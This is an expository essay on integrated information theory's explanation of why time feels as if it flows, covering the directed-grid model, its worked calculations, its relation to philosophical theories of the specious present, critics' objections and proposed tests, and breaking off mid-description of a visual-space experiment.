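# Integrated information theory's account of why time feels as if it flows

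## The feeling of passing time and the theory used to explain it

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, holds that each experience is identical to the causal structure of the physical system that supports it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004 and has since revised it several times with colleagues. Early applications addressed the presence of consciousness, such as why people lose it in dreamless sleep or why damage to the cerebellum leaves it largely intact. Later work addressed what experiences are like. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2025) examines a feature common to most experiences, the feeling that time flows. The paper appeared as an arXiv preprint on 30 November 2024 and in the journal iScience (volume 28, issue 10) in 2025.

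### The extended present

Their example is the start of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, three short notes and a long one. When the fourth note sounds, the first three have ended. A listener still hears the fourth as the close of a four-note figure, because the other three remain in the experience, in order, as notes that have just gone by. The extended present, or specious present, is the short stretch of time that seems present all at once within a single experience. It runs between the now, which feels as if it is happening at this instant, and the then, which feels as if it is just slipping away. A moment is any part of the extended present that a listener can tell apart, from the shortest instant up to the whole.

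Estimates of how long the experienced present lasts differ by a factor of forty. The psychologist William James thought it could last as long as 12 seconds. Later researchers put it at about 3 seconds, based partly on people's ability to hear a rhythm in a row of identical sounds. Experiments with very brief visual displays gave 750 milliseconds, and some philosophers have suggested 300 milliseconds. Comolatti and colleagues review these figures in the preprint, but their argument depends only on the present having some extent.

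Clock time is what a metronome measures. Felt time is a property of experience, and the brain can process clock time without any felt time. Some neurons in the brainstem detect differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Nobody feels these intervals, though they may help a person locate the sound. Cells in the hypothalamus also keep track of the time of day without anyone noticing. Psychologists have studied at length how people estimate and reproduce intervals, but that work explains an ability, and Comolatti and colleagues want to explain the feeling of time passing.

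James's distinction between a succession of experiences and an experience of succession is central to the problem. If each of Beethoven's four notes produced a separate experience containing only that note, the four experiences would follow one another in clock time, and an outside observer could put them in order, but none of them would contain that order. To hear the notes as a sequence, a listener needs a single experience that contains all four and in which the direction from earlier to later is also felt.

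Gładziejewski notes in *Experiencing timelessness and the phenomenology of temporal flow* that several authors have denied that time feels as if it passes, and he grants that the feeling is elusive. But deep meditation and psychedelic drugs can severely disturb the sense of time, and he argues that ordinary experience must have contained something for them to disturb. Even if he is right, it is harder to tell whether introspection can analyze the feeling in enough detail to compare it with a mathematical structure.

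Until recently, IIT had no account of why time feels as if it flows. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, noted that the theory's proponents put the duration of an experience at around a hundred milliseconds, and objected that this described an instant rather than an extended present. Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, in *In search of lost time*, argued that a theory that prioritises first-person experience had overlooked its continuity and flow. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, had already offered an explanation of why space feels extended, which could serve as a model for time. But when Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024) published their online guide, the *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, in June of that year, its entry on time was still labelled "in development". A version of the account then appeared as a chapter of Comolatti's (2024)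 doctoral thesis at the University of Milan, *When lightning strikes the brain*.

### From experience to causal power

Most scientific work on consciousness begins with the brain and asks how it produces experience. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) instead begin with properties that they hold to be true of every conceivable experience, which they call axioms. The first axiom is that experience exists. The other five are that every experience exists for its own subject (intrinsicality); is specific (information); is a whole that cannot be divided into separate experiences (integration); has definite contents, neither less nor more (exclusion); and has a structure of distinguishable parts related to one another (composition).

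Tononi and Boly then restate each axiom as a postulate, a condition on physical causal power. "Physical" here means only what a scientist could establish by manipulating a set of units, such as neurons, and observing what happens. A substrate is such a set in its current state. The integration postulate requires that the substrate's causal power over itself belong to the whole set and not reduce to the powers of separate parts. The composition postulate requires that subsets of the units have their own causes and effects, and that these can overlap.

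The restatement relies on further principles, so it is not a deduction from the axioms. Among these principles are that to exist is to have causal power and that, of several overlapping candidates, only the one with the most integrated power exists. Even the axioms are not equally secure. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, point out in *Integrated information theory* that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption.

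### A worked example

Three units are enough to show how the calculation works. A, B and C are switches in a ring, each either on or off. At each step, B takes A's previous state, C takes B's, and A takes C's. All three are now on.

The analysis starts with the transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for each current state of the substrate. Three switches have eight possible states, so the table has eight rows and eight columns. In the row for "only A on", the entry under "only B on" is 1 and every other entry is 0. To fill in the table, an experimenter would put the ring into each state in turn and record the next state. Watching the ring without intervening would not be enough, because a ring with every switch on stays that way forever and never shows what follows the other states.

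The next quantity, system integrated information (φs), measures how irreducible the system's power over itself is. It is calculated by cutting the system and measuring what is lost. In its current state, the intact ring has a probability of 1 of moving to "all on" next. Cutting the connection from A to B leaves B's next state to chance, which lowers that probability to 1/2. The loss on the effect side is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability before the cut and q is the probability after it. Here the loss is 1 × log₂(2), or one bit. A matching calculation covers causes, and the smaller of the two results is used. Because a system is only as integrated as its weakest link allows, φs is the loss at the weakest cut, after an adjustment for the size of the cut. Every way of dividing the ring cuts at least one connection, so its φs is above zero.

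A complex is a set of units whose φs is higher than that of any set overlapping with it, and in IIT only a complex can be a substrate of consciousness. A and B alone are not a complex. A acts on B, but B acts on A only through C, so a cut from B to A destroys nothing and φs is zero. A single switch is not a complex either, because it does not act on itself. The complex is therefore the whole ring. A complex does not always include every unit. In Tononi and Boly's illustration, two of three units form the complex and the third stays outside it as a background condition.

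For a brain, the search would also have to cover different ways of grouping small elements into larger units and brief updates into longer ones. The relevant grain is the one that gives the highest φs, and the state of the units at that time grain is their macro state. Comolatti and colleagues assume that a macro state lasts about 30 milliseconds.

Once the complex is settled, the calculation turns to its subsets. A subset in its current state is a mechanism. In IIT's vocabulary it "specifies" a cause over certain units, its cause purview, and an effect over certain units, its effect purview. The mechanism and its two purviews together make a causal distinction, provided that the mechanism's power is irreducible and that its cause and effect agree with those of the complex as a whole. In the ring there are three:

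| Mechanism | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A on | C on | B on |
| B on | A on | C on |
| C on | B on | A on |

The ring has seven possible mechanisms, but the three pairs and the full set add no distinctions to those of the single switches. A affects B and B affects C through separate connections, so treating the pair A and B as two single switches loses nothing. The same is true of the other pairs. The full set adds no distinction of its own either, although it is irreducible as a system.

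A causal relation is an overlap between purviews on the same unit in the same state. A's effect and C's cause are both "B on", so the distinctions of A and C overlap on B. There are two more such overlaps, one on C and one on A. If C is turned off and the wiring stays the same, C's cause becomes "B off", which no longer matches A's effect, and C's effect becomes "A off", which no longer matches B's cause. This leaves only the overlap on C.

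A complex's cause-effect structure consists of all its distinctions and relations in its current state. This structure differs from a wiring diagram, as the switch of C shows, and can be much larger. Tononi and Boly give the upper bounds for n two-state units as 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. Three units can therefore have up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations, while ten can have up to 1,023 distinctions and a number of relations with 308 digits. The account of time uses a row of seven units and depends on each distinction having its cause on one side of the mechanism and its effect on the other, as in the ring.

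The procedure assumes that a system's present state alone fixes the probabilities of its next state. Barrett and colleagues argue that brains, at the grains scientists typically use to model them, do not meet this condition because earlier states also matter. They conclude that φs and the cause-effect structure are not well defined for brains, or for real physical systems generally, and add that nobody has computed them for one. The objection does not apply to small models like the ring, which meet the condition by construction. Barrett and colleagues therefore count the derivation of temporal flow among the theory's achievements, and remark that no other major theory of consciousness has produced anything comparable. However, their objection leaves the step from such a model to a brain without firm support.

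### The explanatory identity

The calculation produces only a mathematical object. Tononi and Boly connect this object to experience through the explanatory identity, the further claim that the cause-effect structure of a complex accounts for every property of the experience the complex supports, with no additional ingredients. If the experience has overlapping parts, the structure must have distinctions that overlap in a corresponding way, and if the experience has a direction, the structure must have one too.

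Comolatti and colleagues take the identity between experience and causal structure from IIT as a premise. They ask which kind of substrate has a structure that matches felt time, and the identity is their justification for treating a match as an explanation. The guide by Hendren and colleagues likewise places the identity third in IIT's method, before the explanation of particular contents of experience, which comes fourth. Tononi and Boly think a good match also lends the identity some support. But someone who rejects the identity can accept every calculation in the time paper and conclude only that a certain causal structure resembles the felt present.

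Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which includes the identity between experience and structure, from "weak" IIT, an intermediate position that treats the theory's quantities as explanatory correlates of experience in particular experimental settings. Under the weak version, a match between structure and feeling might help researchers find the neural basis of felt time, but it would not settle what the feeling is.

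### Essential and accidental properties

Flow is not among the axioms. Proponents of IIT call a property essential if no conceivable experience lacks it, and accidental if an experience can have it or lack it. Tononi and Boly hold that an experience for no one is inconceivable, so being for someone is essential. Colour and pain are accidental, because an experience without them is easy to imagine. The wiki's page on *axioms and postulates* also classes space and time, which are less obvious cases, as accidental.

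Tononi and Boly concede that an experience without flow is harder to conceive, but maintain that people can conceive of one and even achieve it. Comolatti and colleagues cite long-standing reports of a state that practitioners of deep meditation call "pure presence", as well as reports from people under psychedelic drugs. These reports are suggestive at best, because someone who remembers a state as timeless may have lost the feeling of flow or may only have stopped attending to it, and it is hard to tell which from a later report. By contrast, Kant, Husserl and Bergson all treated time as a basic ingredient of consciousness.

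Because IIT treats flow as an accidental property of experience, a complex could be conscious without any feeling of time, and in a complex that has the feeling, part of the cause-effect structure can account for it. Comolatti and colleagues therefore need to find a kind of substrate whose structure has the order of felt moments, but they need not show that every conscious system contains one. If flow were essential, IIT would need another axiom and another postulate, and every complex would have to satisfy that postulate, including the undirected lattices that Haun and Tononi connect with the feeling of space.

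## How a directed grid gives rise to a structure of moments

### Four properties of felt time

Comolatti and colleagues find four properties in the felt present: directedness, directed inclusion, directed connection and directed fusion. They hold that these are necessary and sufficient for the experience of time. Beethoven's figure can illustrate all four. Its notes are numbered 1 to 4 here, with note 4 sounding now. A listener can pick out moments of different lengths in it, such as note 3 alone, notes 2 and 3 together, or the whole figure.

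Each moment is directed on its own. Note 3 sits between notes 2 and 4, but it also feels as if it is slipping away from the now and towards the then, and so does any group of notes. Clock time is usually pictured as running the other way, from the present into the future.

Directed inclusion concerns short moments inside longer ones. Comolatti and colleagues call it forward inclusion when the two moments share an ending, as when notes 2 to 4 contain notes 3 and 4, because the shorter moment lies towards the now. In backward inclusion the two share a beginning, as when notes 2 to 4 contain notes 2 and 3.

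Directed connection puts overlapping moments in order. Notes 1 to 3 overlap with notes 2 to 4, and their overlap, notes 2 and 3, is also a moment. Notes 1 to 3 are the predecessor and notes 2 to 4 the successor, and they cannot swap roles. By directed fusion, the two moments also make up a longer one, notes 1 to 4, which contains both and nothing else.

In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) argue for inclusion, connection and fusion by imagining how time would feel without each one. A moment that contained no others would feel like an instant, and a moment that lay inside no other would feel like the whole present. Without connection, successive moments would feel unrelated, at no definite interval from one another, and without fusion, time would feel fragmented.

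The list has exceptions at the edges. An instant contains nothing shorter, nothing contains the whole present, and a moment that reaches up to the now has no successor. A more serious worry is whether introspection can support the whole list. Most listeners would agree that the notes come in order, but it is less obvious that they feel every overlap and every union as a moment in its own right. Comolatti and colleagues concede that time is harder to introspect than space, because attention is too slow to hold steady on something so fleeting, but they still think introspection can reveal all four properties.

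### Seven units in a row

The model is a row of seven units, each either ON (+1) or OFF (−1). In the state analysed, abcDefG, capitals mark the units that are ON. The letters are unit names, not musical pitches. The now is at the right-hand end (G), and the then is at the left-hand end (a). The state therefore stands for a sound at this instant and another a little earlier, with silence at the other moments.

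Each unit connects to itself with weight 0.3, to its left-hand neighbour with weight 0.6 and to its right-hand neighbour with weight 0.1. An inner unit such as D therefore receives its strongest input from e, on the side of the now, and its weakest from c, on the side of the then.

A second set of seven units, outside the row, works as a delay line. It passes sound inputs along step by step from the G end to the a end, and it switches each unit of the row ON or OFF to match. The row's own connections only help each unit stay in the state the delay line has given it; they do not move the pattern along. Comolatti and colleagues assume that in a brain, short-term plasticity, a rapid change in the strength of connections, would help units hold their states.

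The probability that the row's own connections turn a unit ON at the next step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

P(ON) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s Σ wⱼ Iⱼ Iⱼ*))

Here s is the unit's current state, wⱼ is the weight of its input j, Iⱼ is that input's current state, and Iⱼ* is the state in which an experimenter puts it. The product Iⱼ Iⱼ* is +1 if the experimenter leaves the input as it is and −1 if the experimenter reverses it. A separate rule flips any unit that disagrees with its sensory input, and the model uses whichever rule gives a probability further from 1/2. For an inner unit whose state the sensory input leaves alone, the formula gives these values:

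| Inputs | Weighted sum | Chance of being in its current state at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| All as they are | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Weak neighbour reversed | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Unit itself reversed | 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Strong neighbour reversed | −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2 | 0.45 |

Reversing the weak neighbour hardly matters, while reversing the strong one makes the unit more likely than not to change. D therefore depends mostly on e, which is on the side of the now, and for the same reason it acts mostly on c, which is on the side of the then. With D fixed in its current state and all other inputs random, c has a 0.64 chance of keeping its state, compared with 0.57 for D itself and 0.52 for e. A chance of 0.50 would mean D had no influence.

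For a group of units, the full calculation compares every candidate purview, but adding up weights gives a fair idea of the result. The members of the group cDe, for example, send a total weight of 1.0 to D (0.1 from c, 0.3 from D itself and 0.6 from e), 0.9 to c, 0.6 to b, 0.4 to e and 0.1 to f. The group's effect purview consists of the two units that receive the most, c and D. The units that send the most into the group are D (1.0) and e (0.9), followed by f (0.6), c (0.4) and b (0.1). The cause purview is therefore D and e, one step nearer to the now than the effect purview.

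The order within the structure matches the order of the sounds because the strong connections run in the same direction as the delay line. If an engineer reversed the delay line without changing the row, the latest sound would arrive at the end where the effects lie, and the two orders would no longer match. The row itself can be drawn either way round. In the thesis, Comolatti draws it with the now on the left instead, and the causes still lie towards the now.

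### Which groups of units count

Seven units can form 127 groups, counting single units and the full row. Comolatti and colleagues find that 79 of these are irreducible and so specify causal distinctions. An inner unit of the row has three inputs, whereas a switch in the three-switch ring has only one. Neighbours act on the inner unit jointly, and a cut between them loses part of that joint effect.

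Barrett and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that doesn't require calculating integrated information. They say that in a row or lattice of this kind, splitting a contiguous group in two always cuts a direct connection between its members, whereas a group with a gap can be split at the gap without cutting any. Only contiguous groups therefore contribute to the cause-effect structure. The direction comes from the difference between the units that influence a group and those it influences.

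This conveys the main idea but gives the wrong number. A row of seven has only 28 contiguous groups, so at least 51 of the 79 distinctions must come from groups with gaps. A slightly looser rule, which counts every group with no gap wider than one unit, gives exactly 79 for a row of seven. It also gives 133 for a row of eight, the number Haun and Tononi found in their model of space. The rule fits because the units on either side of a single missing unit, such as b and D on either side of c, both act on it, and it acts on both of them. Units separated by a gap of two have no such shared unit.

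Roughly a third of the 79 distinctions come from contiguous units, and Comolatti and colleagues base their account on these. They say that the others, which come from groups of units with gaps, are also directed, but the pair bD casts doubt on this. Only c receives from both b and D, and only c sends to both, so by the model's weights the pair's cause and effect both seem to fall on c, which would leave the distinction without a direction. The explanatory identity requires every part of the structure to have a counterpart in experience, and Comolatti and colleagues have not given one for the groups with gaps. They do say that introspection cannot single out individual distinctions, and that the real correspondence is with larger bundles of distinctions and relations. This makes the demand on introspection more reasonable, but most of the distinctions still have no described role.

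### Four distinctions

Four contiguous groups from the middle of the row are enough to check all four properties. The last column of the table lists the notes of the melody that are related to one another in the same ways.

| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | Counterpart in the melody |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDe | De | cD | notes 2 and 3 |
| bcDe | cDe | bcD | notes 1 to 3 |
| cDef | Def | cDe | notes 2 to 4 |
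| bcDef | cDef | bcDe | notes 1 to 4 |

*Directedness.* In each row of the table, the cause includes a unit at the now end that the effect lacks, and the effect includes a unit at the then end that the cause lacks. For cDe, only the cause includes e and only the effect includes c.

Directed inclusion can be forward or backward. One distinction forward-includes another if its cause contains both the cause and the effect of the other. For example, bcDef forward-includes cDef, just as notes 1 to 4 contain notes 2 to 4 with a shared ending. The cause of bcDef is cDef, which contains Def and cDe, the cause and effect of the distinction cDef. The effect of bcDef does not contain Def, because it lacks f. One distinction backward-includes another if its effect contains both the cause and the effect of the other. The effect of bcDef is bcDe, which contains cDe and bcD, the cause and effect of the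 distinction bcDe, so bcDef backward-includes bcDe. The cause of bcDef does not contain bcD, because it lacks b.

The distinctions cDef and bcDe, which overlap asymmetrically, are an example of directed connection. The effect of cDef and the cause of bcDe are the same three units, c, D and e, but the effect of bcDe and the cause of cDef share only D. This asymmetry makes cDef the successor and bcDe the predecessor. The units they have in common, cDe, also form a distinction. It lies inside the cause of bcDe and the effect of cDef, so the predecessor forward-includes it and the successor backward-includes it, as the definition of directed connection requires.

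The distinctions bcDe, cDef and bcDef illustrate directed fusion. Together, the causes and effects of bcDe and cDef cover units b to f. The cause and effect of bcDef cover exactly the same five units, and bcDef contains bcDe on one side and cDef on the other.

The units that purviews share also have the same state in each purview, as causal relations require, so D is ON wherever it appears. The same pattern recurs along the row wherever there are enough units on each side. Comolatti and colleagues call a cause-effect structure with all four properties a flow. Nothing in a flow moves, since all of its distinctions belong to a single state of the row. Its direction is an asymmetry in how those distinctions overlap.

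The checks are easy to reproduce, and the four distinctions have the order that the definitions require. This is less surprising given that the modellers chose a row whose connections already favour one direction. The calculation still adds a good deal, since a one-way ring also has a direction but yields no distinctions longer than a single unit. But it cannot show that felt time has these four properties, a claim that rests on introspection.

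### Duration, location, boundary and interval

Comolatti and colleagues define several other features of felt time using only the relations above. The period that a moment covers is the set of all moments it contains. A moment's temporal location is the set of all moments that contain it. Its duration is the number of instants (the smallest distinctions) it contains.

On the grid, bcDe and cDef have the same duration, cDe is shorter, and bcDef is longer. cDe and Def, its neighbour on the now side, have the same duration but different locations. Both lie inside cDef and bcDef, but only cDe lies inside bcDe. A moment's place in the present is therefore defined by its relations to other moments, without a clock or numbered scale.

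The boundary of a moment consists of its shortest predecessor and its shortest successor. For the moment spanning notes 2 and 3, these are the shortest moment that straddles its beginning and the shortest that straddles its end. The interval between two moments is the shortest moment that connects to both. For example, the interval between notes 1 and 4 is the shortest moment that reaches into both notes.

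With these definitions, we can compare the lengths of moments within the same present. The definitions do not determine how fast time seems to pass, and Comolatti and colleagues explicitly leave that feeling out of what they mean by flow.

### The contrast with space

The model of time closely follows Haun and Tononi's model of space in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, which calls the parts of experienced space "spots". A spot can be as small as a single star or as large as the whole night sky. One spot can contain another (inclusion), two spots can overlap in a third (connection), and spots can combine into a larger one (fusion). However, spots have no direction, so a patch of sky does not feel as if it is slipping towards the patch next to it.

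The undirected grid was a row of eight units, each with a connection of weight 1 to itself and of weight 1/4 to each neighbour. With every unit OFF, 133 of the 255 possible mechanisms were irreducible. The pair CD had both its cause and its effect over C and D, because C and D each receive a total weight of 1.25 from the pair, while B and E receive only 0.25. The weights each unit sends into the pair add up to the same totals.

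Proponents of IIT call a distinction reflexive when its cause and effect fall on the same units. Grasso and colleagues compare the mechanism CDE in two grids. Its cause and effect are both over CDE in an undirected grid, but in a directed grid its cause is over DE and its effect is over CD. Every overlap between two reflexive distinctions is the same on the cause side as on the effect side, so neither can be the predecessor of the other.

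| | Undirected grid | Directed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral connections | equal in both directions | stronger in one direction |
| Cause and effect of a contiguous group | over the same units | shifted apart by one unit |
| Parts of the experience | spots | moments |
| Feeling the grid would explain | extendedness | flow |

The two models differ in their activation rules, weights and states as well as in direction, so comparing the published results does not isolate what produces the flow. Changing only the lateral weights of the time model gives a cleaner comparison. If both were 0.35 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the group cDe would send 1.0 to D and 0.65 to each of c and e, and it would receive the same amounts from them. Cause and effect would then no longer lean to opposite sides, so the unequal weights are responsible for the lean.

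The account is attractive partly because this shared framework lets proponents explain why space and time both feel extended and, by changing one feature of the wiring, why only time feels directed. But a fault in the treatment of space, such as an error in the list of properties identified through introspection, would probably carry over to the treatment of time.

### The larger complex

Comolatti and colleagues calculate the distinctions of the seven units and examine the relations between pairs of them. They assume, but do not compute, that the row belongs to a larger complex. This assumption matters because a row with the same weights could lie outside every complex, as the delay line does in the model, and then no one would experience its order.

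The rest of the complex could also change the result, because its units would connect to the row and give some groups causes and effects beyond the seven units. The published calculation leaves out these connections, so it does not show that the same distinctions would remain if they were included.

Comolatti and colleagues use the wider complex to explain two familiar features of felt time. The first is that people usually feel centred in the now, which stands out more than the then. They suggest that the now end of a directed grid has denser connections to the brain areas that drive action, and that these connections bind it to the rest of the structure through many more relations. The second is that a sudden note, or a sudden pause in a steady sound, stands out without interrupting the flow. They attribute this to a local thickening and warping of the structure when particular units switch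 ON or OFF and interact with higher-level areas. Both explanations are conjectures, because the seven-unit model contains neither those areas nor the connections to them.

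## Whether a single brain state can contain felt succession

Comolatti and colleagues derive an entire present, with a now, a then and an order between them, from one state of the seven-unit row. They claim that felt time is a structure that a single macro state of the brain specifies, not a process that lasts as long as it seems to.

The delay line makes this claim possible. It moves each sound along by one unit about every 30 milliseconds, so its seven units hold a trace of roughly the last 210 milliseconds. In the state abcDefG, the sound at D came about 90 milliseconds before the one at G, but both traces exist at the same time. The macro state lasts 30 milliseconds of clock time, while the listener feels a present seven times as long.

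Comolatti and colleagues chose 210 milliseconds for convenience. At the same grain, a present of 300 milliseconds needs 10 units, one of 3 seconds needs 100, and the 12 seconds James allowed needs 400. Longer rows also need a more reliable delay line. If each step passes a sound along correctly 99% of the time, the sound survives the six steps across a seven-unit line about 94% of the time, but the 99 steps across a 100-unit line only about 37% of the time. Large groups of neurons might do much better, but the model assumes a reliable line.

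In IIT, a frozen state can have causes and effects because the theory defines them by the probabilities of what would happen if the units were in various states. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) makes explicit that the structure depends on these hypothetical transitions, none of which has to take place.

On this account, the felt order of events can differ from the order in which they reach the brain, as it would with a reversed delay line. Comolatti and colleagues expect the two orders to agree in a brain well adapted to its environment, but they allow for some revision. In several effects in hearing and vision, a later stimulus changes how people experience an earlier one. Higher brain areas might produce such effects by switching units near the "then" end after the original sound is over.

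### Three theories of the extended present

Philosophers disagree about how long an experience of change itself lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes three positions. Some philosophers hold that consciousness is momentary and that people are never directly aware of change. Others agree that it is momentary but think people can still be aware of change. Still others think consciousness extends through time. These views correspond roughly to what Comolatti and colleagues call snapshot, retentional and extensional theories.

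Snapshot theories describe the stream of consciousness as a series of brief, static experiences. Comolatti and colleagues agree that each experience lasts only about 30 milliseconds before another replaces it, but they think a single experience can have the structure of a flow. Such an experience has an order within it, which is what James's experience of succession requires.

Retentional theories, which go back to Husserl, are the closest to IIT's account. They hold that at each instant a person has an impression of what is happening now, fainter "retentions" of what has just passed, and "protentions" of what is about to come. The act of experiencing is momentary, but it presents a stretch of time. Comolatti and colleagues accept this, and object only that retentional theorists describe succession without analysing its relations or proposing a physical counterpart. They only sketch their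 own account of protention, suggesting that grids at higher levels of the auditory system might extend past the now, so that imagining the next note of a familiar tune switches on units there.

Extensional theorists think that an experience lasts as long as the events it presents, so a present that feels half a second long takes half a second to occur. Comolatti and colleagues agree that relations of succession bind the parts of the present together, but deny that these parts are spread over clock time. They question how parts that exist at different times could physically overlap, since a relation in IIT requires an overlap on the same units in the same state, which is possible only for parts that exist together. An extensional theorist can reply that this is IIT's own definition of a relation, which others don't have to adopt.

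*Experience and Time* argues, independently of IIT, that temporally extended experiences would depend implausibly on the future. If an experience takes half a second, for example, what someone undergoes halfway through depends partly on what happens in the next quarter of a second. The single-state account avoids this difficulty. It is essentially a retentional theory with a proposed physical basis, and each experience lasts only as long as a snapshot.

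### The argument by premises

Besides the calculation itself, the argument needs three premises:

1. Any experience whose parts have directedness, directed inclusion, directed connection and directed fusion feels as if it flows.
2. A cause-effect structure that matches an experience explains how the experience feels.
3. The human brain contains directed grids, and they belong to its main complex, the one that supports the person's consciousness.

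It is hard to show that the four properties suffice for flow. Someone can picture a musical scale all at once, from high to low. The pictured scale has a direction, and its stretches contain shorter stretches, overlap with others and combine into longer ones, yet nothing in it seems to slip away. Comolatti and colleagues could reply that, unlike a moment, a stretch of the scale does not point away from itself. But on the grid, pointing away amounts to having a cause and an effect that lean to opposite sides. Comolatti and colleagues do not explain why this lean should feel like slipping away rather than like some other kind of order.

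IIT's explanatory identity requires the structure of an experience to match a physical structure, and time poses a special problem for it. Brain activity itself takes time, whereas nothing in the brain turns red when a person sees red. In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann argue that a strict match therefore requires a physical structure that is itself extended and continuous. Singhal and colleagues likewise think the identity points towards an extensional theory. Comolatti and colleagues instead look for a match between relations, so that the order of moments corresponds to an order among distinctions. The identity alone does not settle which kind of match is right, and IIT's proponents rely on the further commitment that a cause-effect structure belongs to a system in its current state.

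Comolatti and colleagues say that little is known about whether the brain has directed grids or where they might be. They conjecture that these grids are in the cortical areas that process sound, speech and music, because these experiences are so closely tied to time. Areas that process visual motion might combine directed and undirected grids. The evidence they cite shows that the auditory regions matter for hearing and that the main complex is probably towards the back and centre of the cortex, but it does not show rows of neurons with stronger connections in one direction.

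The anatomy would also have to be more complicated than the model. The auditory cortex sorts neurons by pitch, and Comolatti and colleagues suggest a separate grid for each frequency band, with connections between the grids. Each grid would then need its own ordering by delay. They also expect the brain's grids to serve as both delay lines and substrates of flow, whereas in the model separate units outside the complex produce the delays. If the row had to pass its own activity along, its units would follow different rules, and the calculation would need repeating.

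### Objections from researchers on time

Two groups criticised IIT's treatment of time before this account existed. Kent and Wittmann distinguish "functional moments", which last a few hundred milliseconds at most and are not conscious in themselves, from the "experienced moment", which lasts a few seconds. For example, a listener hears "Hey Jude" as two words in order and also as one phrase. In *Time consciousness*, they object that IIT covers only functional moments and calculates integrated information at a single point in time, when it needs a measure that spans many points.

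Comolatti and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that a single point cannot contain an extended present. A state can occupy a brief interval and still specify an order among traces from a longer one. They can say only that a longer grid would support a longer present, and nobody has calculated the structure of a 100-unit grid. The case for a present of several seconds is also inconclusive. Kent and Wittmann cite findings that people group beats into units of a few seconds and keep time best with intervals of up to three seconds. These findings measure ability, and Kent and Wittmann warn against confusing the timing of behaviour with the experience of time.

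Singhal and colleagues focus more on what joins one experience to the next. They quote a 2015 passage in which Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch described the "seemingly continuous" stream of experience as a succession of snapshots over non-overlapping time windows. They argue that if continuity is only apparent, IIT treats a real feature of experience as an illusion and undermines its own claim of identity.

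Comolatti and colleagues appear to have dropped the requirement that windows not overlap. They say that, in principle, the brain specifies a new structure at every tick of clock time, and these ticks are far shorter than a macro state. Neighbouring structures are therefore identical or nearly so, which explains why experience does not seem to jump. However, two experiences can be almost identical without being parts of one continuous experience, and the account supplies no relation between them.

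Singhal and colleagues also argue that experience has several nested timescales, while IIT allows only one grain at a time. In one of their examples, people listening to speech follow both sounds that last milliseconds and intonation that takes seconds. In another, a melody repeats the same five notes in three successive bars, and the notes sound different in the third bar because of the first two. The directed grid answers part of this objection because it contains short moments nested inside longer ones at a single grain, so it can place a note within a phrase if the phrase fits on the grid. For longer spans, Comolatti and colleagues appeal to connections between grids at different levels of the brain, but they have not modelled these connections.

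A harder case is a series of beats with bursts of noise between them. People hear each beat lead to the next, as if the noise were not part of the sequence. On a single grid, any contiguous group that contains two of the beats also contains the noise between them. If the beats and the noise differed in pitch, parallel grids might hold them separately, but this too has yet to be calculated.

To repair the theory, Singhal and colleagues propose an additional axiom that every experience is an extended, continuous and directed temporal whole. Comolatti and colleagues decline to make time essential to experience because some people report timeless experiences. Singhal and colleagues had already challenged an earlier version of this reply. They point out that people also describe such states as lacking perspective, composition and specific content, so the same reports would count against IIT's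 existing axioms. The states might also keep some temporal properties, such as persistence, while losing others.

The 2025 paper does not meet this challenge. IIT's proponents can partly answer it with reports that describe meditation as "pure extendedness", which Grasso and colleagues mention in connection with space. A state that still feels extended has parts and relations, so it would satisfy the axiom of composition. But this answer relies on some descriptions of the state and sets others aside, and nobody has given an independent reason for choosing among them. A limited search found no direct reply to the paper from either group of critics.

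### What the account predicts

Comolatti and colleagues make several predictions about what should happen to experience if the grid changes:

| Property of the grid | Predicted effect on experience |
|---|---|
| Number of units | More units give a longer present |
| Time grain at which the units update | A coarser grain gives longer instants |
| Artificial activation near one end | A stimulus feels as if it is happening now (now end) or happened earlier (then end) |
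| Strength of connections, whatever the level of activity | The flow changes, and time may seem to speed up or slow down |

Some findings fit the predictions about length and grain but support them only weakly. Higher areas of the brain respond to longer stretches of input, as one would expect if they had longer grids, but most theories of perception can accommodate that. Experiments on flicker and on the order of brief stimuli put the shortest felt instant at 10 to 60 milliseconds, depending on the method. The assumed grain of 30 milliseconds falls in this range, but Comolatti and colleagues chose it with these results in mind. A real test would derive the grain from the brain's causal structure and then compare it with the felt instant.

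The predictions about stimulation and connection strength would be more informative to test. If experience depended only on neural activity, a change in connections that did not change activity should make no difference to experience. However, the definition of flow leaves out felt speed, so the calculation does not show how a change in connections would make time seem faster or slower.

Integrated information theory's account predicts that the substrate of the present is a single macro state, not a sequence of neural events that lasts as long as the present. Recording brain activity will not easily test this prediction, because the delay line takes 210 milliseconds to fill. An experimenter would see a sequence of events that long whether the extensional theory or the single-state account was correct.

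A limited search found no tests of these predictions. Grasso and colleagues restate them in their 2026 chapter without citing any.

### The nearest tests concern space

Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*. They reasoned that if connections within the visual cortex determine how far apart two places look, strengthening those connections should make the places look closer together. Thirty adults watched two points, one above the other, flash in synchrony 275 times in each two-minute training session. Before and after training, they compared the distance between two dots in the trained half of the visual field with that between two dots in the other half. Each person completed seven runs with different separations between the flashing points.

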